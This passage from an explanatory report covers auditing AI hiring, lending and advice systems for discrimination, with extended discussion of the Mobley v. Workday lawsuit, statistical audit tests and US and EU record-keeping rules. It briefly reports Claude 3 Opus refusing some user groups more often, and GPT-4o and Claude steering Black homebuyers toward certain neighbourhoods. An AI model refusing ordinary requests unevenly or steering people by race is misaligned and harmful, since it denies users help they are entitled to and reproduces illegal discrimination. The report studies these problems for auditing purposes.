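
The two groups have the same rate of mistakes, but dividing by appeals makes the assistant seem to refuse the second group on weaker grounds, and dividing by refusals makes it seem to do the reverse. People with little education or weak English may be the least likely to appeal, so the distortion could be greatest for the users Claude 3 Opus refused most.

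Appeals could serve as outcomes if the developer also sent reviewers a random sample of uncontested refusals. Even then, reviewers could judge only whether a request looked harmful under the developer's rules, not what the user would have done.

### Advice that differs in kind

An assistant can answer every user and still treat them differently, which a refusal rate would not detect. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Llama 3 and Qwen3 changed their answers according to the user's implied age, religion or region for at least half of the questions in some applications.

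*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 506 everyday decisions in which GPT-5.4 chose differently when it played people from different groups. Each decision had two reasonable options, and the model usually played 20 invented people per group. Only 25% of its very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the characters with other political views did. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels over informal ones 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters.

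Each of these choices has two options, so an auditor could fit a cut-off to them, but the cut-off wouldn't be a level of risk. No recorded outcome shows that the online census form is right and the paper one wrong, so an outcome test has nothing to compare. The difference can still matter. Alexander and colleagues point out that an agent that texts a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate leaves its user with less evidence for a later complaint.

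The atlas can't show how common such differences are, because the researchers searched for them and rewrote scenarios that didn't produce one. The model was also playing characters with assigned personalities and preferences rather than acting for a real user. But the differences don't seem limited to GPT-5.4. In a subset of 306 decisions, two other models ranked the groups in broadly the same order more than 90% of the time.

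Housing advice has many possible answers instead of two. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to recommend five zip codes to homebuyers in four US cities. The buyers said they were Black, Hispanic or white, or didn't mention race. Directing buyers to different areas because of their race is called steering, and the US Fair Housing Act prohibits it.

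In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude steered Black buyers with families mainly to majority-Black areas on the South Side, many of which had high poverty or unemployment. They steered other buyers with the same preferences mainly to the North Side. In Houston, however, adding preferences removed or reversed the steering of Black buyers towards Black areas.

The researchers measured steering by correlating how often a model recommended an area with the racial make-up of its residents. That correlation alone can mislead, because a model might send everyone to mostly white areas. A more direct measure compares the recommendations themselves. If $p_A(z)$ and $p_B(z)$ are the shares of two groups' recommendations that go to area $z$, the difference is

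$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left|p_A(z) - p_B(z)\right|$$

This measure is 0 if both groups get the same mix of areas and 1 if they have no areas in common. An auditor would have to compare it with the difference between repeated answers to the same buyer, since some variation is random.

A paired test works for housing advice, but a threshold test doesn't, because the model isn't accepting or refusing anyone. An outcome test would need a measure of how well the advice turned out, such as whether buyers were satisfied with their homes. But buyers whom the model steered might well be satisfied because they never saw the areas it recommended to others.

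## Mobley v. Workday: the data an audit needs and who holds it

Hiring leaves a fuller record than a chat assistant's refusals do. An employer knows whom it turned down and can see a year later how well its new employees are doing. But the record is usually split among the employer, the vendor of its screening software and the developer of the underlying model. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over AI hiring tools, the two sides have spent much of 2026 arguing over who must hand over which records.

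### The claims and the rulings

Workday sells human-resources software, including a platform employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers using its AI tools and that all of them rejected him (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Three more named plaintiffs have joined him, and the suit now alleges discrimination by race, age, disability and sex. Workday denies wrongdoing, arguing that its tools evaluate qualifications and that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants.

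A hundred rejections can be weak evidence of unequal treatment. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one applicant in 2,600 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But for jobs where only 2% of applications succeed, it would happen to about one in eight. Detecting unequal treatment requires comparing the applicant's results with those of similar applicants from other groups, which an individual applicant can't know.

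The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. In July 2024, it allowed the applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the court distinguished Workday from a company that sells a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet company is not responsible if an employer uses its product to filter out everyone over 40, but Workday's tools allegedly take part in the screening themselves. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case rests on disparate impact.

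On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people aged 40 and over can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) sets out what the plaintiffs must eventually prove:

- a significant disparate impact on older applicants
- the specific practice responsible
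- a causal link between the two.

Lin held that the same evidence could settle these points for everyone in the collective, even though employers give the recommendations different weight. The standard at that stage was low, roughly whether the allegations were plausible, and Workday could ask her to reconsider once the parties had exchanged evidence.

In 2026, the court also confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court kept the California-law claims in the case in June and refused in July to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately. The plaintiffs asked on September 14 to proceed as a class action. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on March 9,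 2027.

### Does Workday's software apply one standard?

The case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

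Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's November filings. Workday argues that two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and Workday argues that their recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored the great majority of the people who joined the collective.

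The plaintiffs allege that the features share a flaw because Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, and so reproduces the biases behind earlier hiring. Workday disputes this. In 2025, the plaintiffs persuaded Judge Lin that using the AI system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants could count as a single policy.

Each side may be right about a different threshold. Suppose one employer interviews everyone Candidate Skills Match labels "strong" or "good", and another interviews only those labelled "strong". The employers have different thresholds, as Workday argues. But if the software fails to recognise skills that older applicants describe in dated terms, older applicants must be better qualified than younger ones to get the same label, and both employers would hold them to a higher standard as a result. An auditor could look for this by comparing how well older and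 younger hires with the same label do in the job.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This shows little either way, because most applications fail whoever screens them. A comparison of rates would be more informative, as in this invented example:

| Share of applicants who get an interview | Under 40 | 40 and over | Gap |
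|---|---|---|---|
| Feature switched off | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| Feature switched on | 10% | 6% | 4 points |

Most older applicants would report only rejections in both rows, even though the feature may have eliminated interviews for a third of those who would otherwise have had one. Employers that switch a feature on may differ from those that don't, so comparing the same employers before and after the change would be better. Even a clear result would establish a disparate impact and not a double standard, since the software might be measuring a job-relevant skill that fewer older applicants have. The distinction matters in court because an employer can defend a disparate impact on older people by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

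Any such comparison requires applicants' ages. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include ages, so their expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. If so, that is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have to prove their case, but it isn't evidence that the software treats age groups equally. Members of the collective could supply their ages, but they are all 40 or over, so their records alone provide no younger group for comparison.

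### Who had to hand over what

The plaintiffs are partly responsible for the gap in the data. Lin wrote in her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. Workday had given them a list of customers on October 7, 2025, but by January they had not subpoenaed any employers.

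The plaintiffs later asked the court to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on May 29, 2026. As CDF Labor Law (2026) explains, a party to a lawsuit must produce only what is in its possession, custody or control, and under Workday's standard contract the customer owns its content. According to Strydom, the court also found in July that Workday does not possess the data, even though they are stored on its servers. Customers keep the data in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it from freely accessing.

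The plaintiffs therefore have to ask employers one at a time. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some employers had already responded to subpoenas by referring the plaintiffs back to Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this between themselves.

The May ruling also kept Workday's own bias tests confidential. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects the test data, because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday mentions its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but she decided this did not waive the privilege. Outsiders therefore know that Workday tests its software for bias but can't check which test it uses.

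Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that other companies put lawyers in charge of their bias testing too. That would make sense for each company but leave everyone else with less evidence. Part of Beeler's reasoning was that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, so a legal duty to report test results could weaken this protection.

Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, and Beeler ordered it to give the plaintiffs its EEO-1 reports and the documents it prepared for the federal office that oversees government contractors. EEO-1 reports count a company's employees by job category, race and sex. They leave out rejected applicants and ages, so they can't support any of the tests. But Workday should also have the applications for its own vacancies, its software's scores, its recruiters' decisions and the later performance of the people it hired, which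 may be nearly everything an outcome test needs.

### The data each test needs

The table shows what an auditor needs for each test. "Score check" means comparing the outcomes of people from different groups who received the same score.

| Data | Benchmark test | Robust outcome test | Marginal outcome test | Threshold test | Score check | Paired test | Who usually holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
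| Group membership | needed | needed | needed | needed | needed | auditor sets it | employer or lender, if it asked |
| Decisions | needed | needed | needed | needed | – | test produces them | employer or lender, often on the vendor's servers |
| Scores | – | – | helpful | – | needed | helpful | employer or lender, in its account with the vendor |
| Outcomes for accepted people | – | needed | needed | needed | needed | – | employer or lender |
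| Outcomes for refused people | – | – | helpful | – | helpful | – | other employers and lenders, credit bureaus, government |
| Deployer and model version | helpful | helpful | helpful | needed | helpful | needed | vendor and model developer |
| Ability to rerun the agent | – | – | helpful | – | – | needed | vendor and model developer |

The marginal outcome test also needs decisions made at different levels of strictness, such as those before and after someone moved a cut-off. For the threshold test, the auditor needs to know which deployer made each decision, because the test compares deployers as the North Carolina study compared police departments.

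No test strictly requires outcomes for refused people, which are the hardest data to get because of selective labels. A credit bureau may have a record of whether a rejected borrower repaid a similar loan from another lender. The quarterly wage records that US states collect for unemployment insurance could show whether rejected applicants found work and what they earned. These records are imperfect substitutes because they also reflect other lenders' terms and other employers' decisions.

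Audits often lack data on applicants' group membership. Many US employers invite applicants to state their race and sex, but some applicants decline, and employers rarely ask for age. Lenders generally may not ask about race for most consumer loans other than mortgages.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

Auditors often fill this gap with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and updates it with the applicant's neighbourhood, using census data for both. For race $r$, surname $s$ and neighbourhood $g$,

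$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black then rise from 1.5 to 3, a probability of 75%. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

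Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give the wrong answer about decisions. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants who are each 75% likely to be Black and 1,000 who are each 25% likely to be Black, and all the others are white. The lender approves 45% of the first pool and 55% of the second. Two quite different lenders could produce these records:

| | Lender that penalises race | Lender that penalises neighbourhood |
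|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the first pool (Black, white) | 40%, 60% | 45%, 45% |
| Approvals in the second pool (Black, white) | 40%, 60% | 55%, 55% |
| True gap between Black and white applicants | 20 points | 5 points |

An auditor can't tell from the records which method to use to estimate the gap. Labelling everyone in the first pool Black and everyone in the second white gives 10 points, which is wrong for both lenders. Weighting each applicant by the probability of being Black gives 5 points, which is right only for the lender that penalises neighbourhood. Extrapolating from the two pools to applicants who are certainly Black or certainly white gives 20 points, which is right only for the lender that penalises race.

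In an outcome test, errors in classifying race affect both the decision rates and the outcome rates. If the errors are unrelated to anything else, they make the two groups' rates more similar. The robust outcome test will then tend to miss double standards more than falsely detect them, because small differences are harder to tell from chance. But the errors are sometimes related to other traits. For example, Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods may be richer than other Black applicants, and the method will classify many of them as white.

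It would not help much with the main claim against Workday either, because surnames and addresses reveal little about age. An auditor could estimate age from the year an applicant graduated, but older applicants who fear discrimination may leave that year out, and they may differ from those who include it. The plaintiffs had also asked for applicants' names, but Beeler treated the request as moot because the plaintiffs had stated in their subpoenas that they did not need them. If the employers' data do not include race and sex, the plaintiffs' expert could not infer them from names.

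### Approving a random few near the cut-off

Random approvals supply outcomes for people the agent would normally refuse. Suppose a lender's agent refuses everyone it gives less than a 70% chance of repaying. The lender takes the applicants who scored between 60% and 70% and approves one in ten by lottery:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 60–70% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved by lottery | 400 | 200 |
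| Repaid | 264 (66%) | 148 (74%) |

The scores are about right for group A but too low for group B, whose members repay more often than the 70% the lender wants. The lender has been turning away good borrowers from group B and holding them to a higher standard.

This evidence is expensive to collect. In the example, 188 of the 600 borrowers default, and the true difference between the groups could still be anywhere from almost 0 to 16 points. Halving that range would take four times as many loans. A lender can reduce the cost by making the loans small, but people may repay small loans more reliably than large ones.

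The lender can also give applicants close to the cut-off a better chance in the lottery than those further away. The auditor must then weight each loan by the number of refused applicants it represents. If $q_i$ is borrower $i$'s chance of approval and $Y_i$ is 1 for those who repay, the estimated repayment rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i Y_i / q_i}{\sum_i 1 / q_i}$$

This works only if the lender records $q_i$ when it makes the decision. Otherwise, an auditor who later finds an approval below the cut-off can't tell whether it came from the lottery or from a manager who made an exception.

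An employer is unlikely to hire people at random, but it could interview some at random. The interview result would then be the outcome, so interviewer bias would affect the test. An easier experiment is possible with software like Workday's, where the employer's recruiters have the final say. The employer could hide the software's label from recruiters for a random half of applications and compare the gap between older and younger applicants in each half. This would measure the label's effect on older applicants, which is the causal question in the lawsuit, but not whether the label is accurate.

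### Replaying stored applications

An auditor with access to the agent can run old applications through it. This allows the auditor to do a paired test on real files and to produce scores for people whose employer never switched the feature on. In the Workday case, such scores could show whether older applicants tend to get lower labels, but not that the software harmed anyone it never scored at the time.

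The replay has to reproduce the original conditions, including the model version, the employer's settings and, for a ranking, the other applicants. This is often impossible a year later because, as Facchini found, developers replace their models. An employer that rents its model cannot prevent this, so an audit can end when the developer retires a version.

Before changing any names, the auditor should replay the files unchanged and compare the answers with the original log. If 4% of the answers differ, the cause is the agent's inconsistency or a missing setting. If changing the names then alters 5% of the answers, most of those changes probably have nothing to do with the names, and the auditor should check whether the changes favour one group.

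A replay also covers only the applicants in the archive. Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) says that historical data may miss how a system responds to new job postings and changing applicants. The consultancy recommends adding matched pairs of realistic résumés.

Researchers could run that test without Workday's help by sending invented applications to employers, as Kline and colleagues did. They would see only the employer's reply, so they would measure the combined effect of the software and the recruiter. If they knew which employers had enabled the features, they could compare the gap between older and younger applicants at those employers with the gap elsewhere.

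### Access for outside auditors

Employers and lenders have good reasons not to publish applicants' files, but an outside auditor can write the analysis, run it on the company's own computers without seeing anyone's name, and leave with only the results. For the robust outcome test, each employer would report just three counts for each group: how many people applied, how many it accepted, and how many of those accepted did well.

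An audit gets harder when different organizations hold the data for one applicant. If the vendor has the score and the employer has the performance review, somebody has to match them using an identifier common to both systems. Failed matches can distort the result if they are more common in one group, for instance among people who change their surname when they marry.

Small numbers are another difficulty. If an employer hired 12 people over 40, moving one of them from success to failure changes the outcome rate by about 8 percentage points, and the employer may suppress the count or add random noise to it for privacy. Pooling employers gives larger numbers but again mixes different standards, so the auditor should test each large employer separately and pool only those with similar settings.

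An auditor also has to trust that the company has handed over the complete record. A vendor that chooses which customers' data to include could leave out the ones with the worst results. To guard against this, the auditor can choose the employers and the period, and check the totals against something the company can't easily change, such as the number of job offers on its payroll system.

### New York City's bias audits

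New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known US law that requires employers to test hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement have had to publish a summary of an independent bias audit done within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and each sex that the tool selects or scores above the median, then divides each share by the highest share.

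That is a benchmark test with no adjustment for qualifications. The law doesn't require outcome data, so the published summaries can't support an outcome test. It also doesn't cover age or disability, so an audit under it would not address the age claim against Workday. The city does not allow auditors to infer race or sex, which avoids the errors described above but leaves out everyone who declined to state their race or sex.

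Pooling data across jobs can also hide disparities within each job. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. The combined rates are equal and the tool passes, although in each job one group's selection rate is two-thirds of the other's. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that pass audits yet discriminate by race and role.

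Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but employers have had little reason to fear them. In December 2025, the New York state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

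### Mortgage records and federal retention rules

Mortgage lending has much better public data. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most US lenders report every application with the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex, age and income, along with the decision and any reasons for refusal. Anyone can use the public file for a benchmark test. Regulators also receive credit scores and the recommendation of any automated underwriting system, so they can compare applicants with the same score and check whether loan officers override the system more often for one group.

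The file does not show who repaid, so an auditor running an outcome test has to match it to another source, as Bowen and colleagues did with Freddie Mac's records. Lenders also report the type of underwriting system but not the version of a language model or its instructions, so an auditor could not tell from the file whether the agent changed halfway through the year.

Federal rules require lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision. That is long enough to replay recent applications and observe early defaults, but too short to measure the long-run profit that exposed the British lender's double standard. Employers generally have to keep applications for only one year unless someone files a discrimination charge. By the time an employer knows how well its new staff perform, it may have deleted the files of the people it rejected.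 An auditor could still run the ordinary outcome test, but not the robust one, which also requires the number of applicants from each group.

### California's four-year rule

California's civil rights regulations go further. Since October 1, 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, along with other employment records. This covers the system's inputs and outputs and any data used to adapt it for a particular employer. Employers must also keep data on applicants' race, sex and national origin, separately from the applications.

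Together with performance reviews, these records would support a benchmark test, a robust outcome test and a score check by race or sex. Four years is also long enough to see how new employees perform. But the rules do not require employers to run any test or publish the data, so outsiders would normally need a lawsuit or a state investigation to get it. The required records also do not include applicants' ages.

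A separate set of California privacy rules gives individuals more access. From January 1, 2027, if a business uses automated technology to make significant decisions, such as hiring, people can ask it how the system worked and how it reached a result about them. Applicants, including members of the Workday collective, could pool their answers. The pooled answers could help identify which employers used a tool, but they would be a poor basis for comparing groups because they would come from people who suspected a problem.

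### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. These systems must automatically log events, and the provider and the company using the system must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

Logs that record each decision and the system version would help with a benchmark test if someone could add group membership. The six-month minimum is too short for most outcome tests, because few loans default and few employees show how well they perform in that time. Companies would have to keep the logs longer or save a smaller record of scores and decisions. The Act does offer a route to a paired test, because an equality body or similar authority can ask the market regulator to organise technical testing if a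 system's documentation isn't enough to establish whether it has violated fundamental rights.

European data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and religion, which makes group comparisons difficult. An exception in the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, so an auditor who wants to repeat the test after the next model update may have to collect it again. Age and sex do not count as sensitive data, so a European audit for the kind of age discrimination alleged against Workday would not need the exception. It would still need a lawful reason to process the applicants' data.
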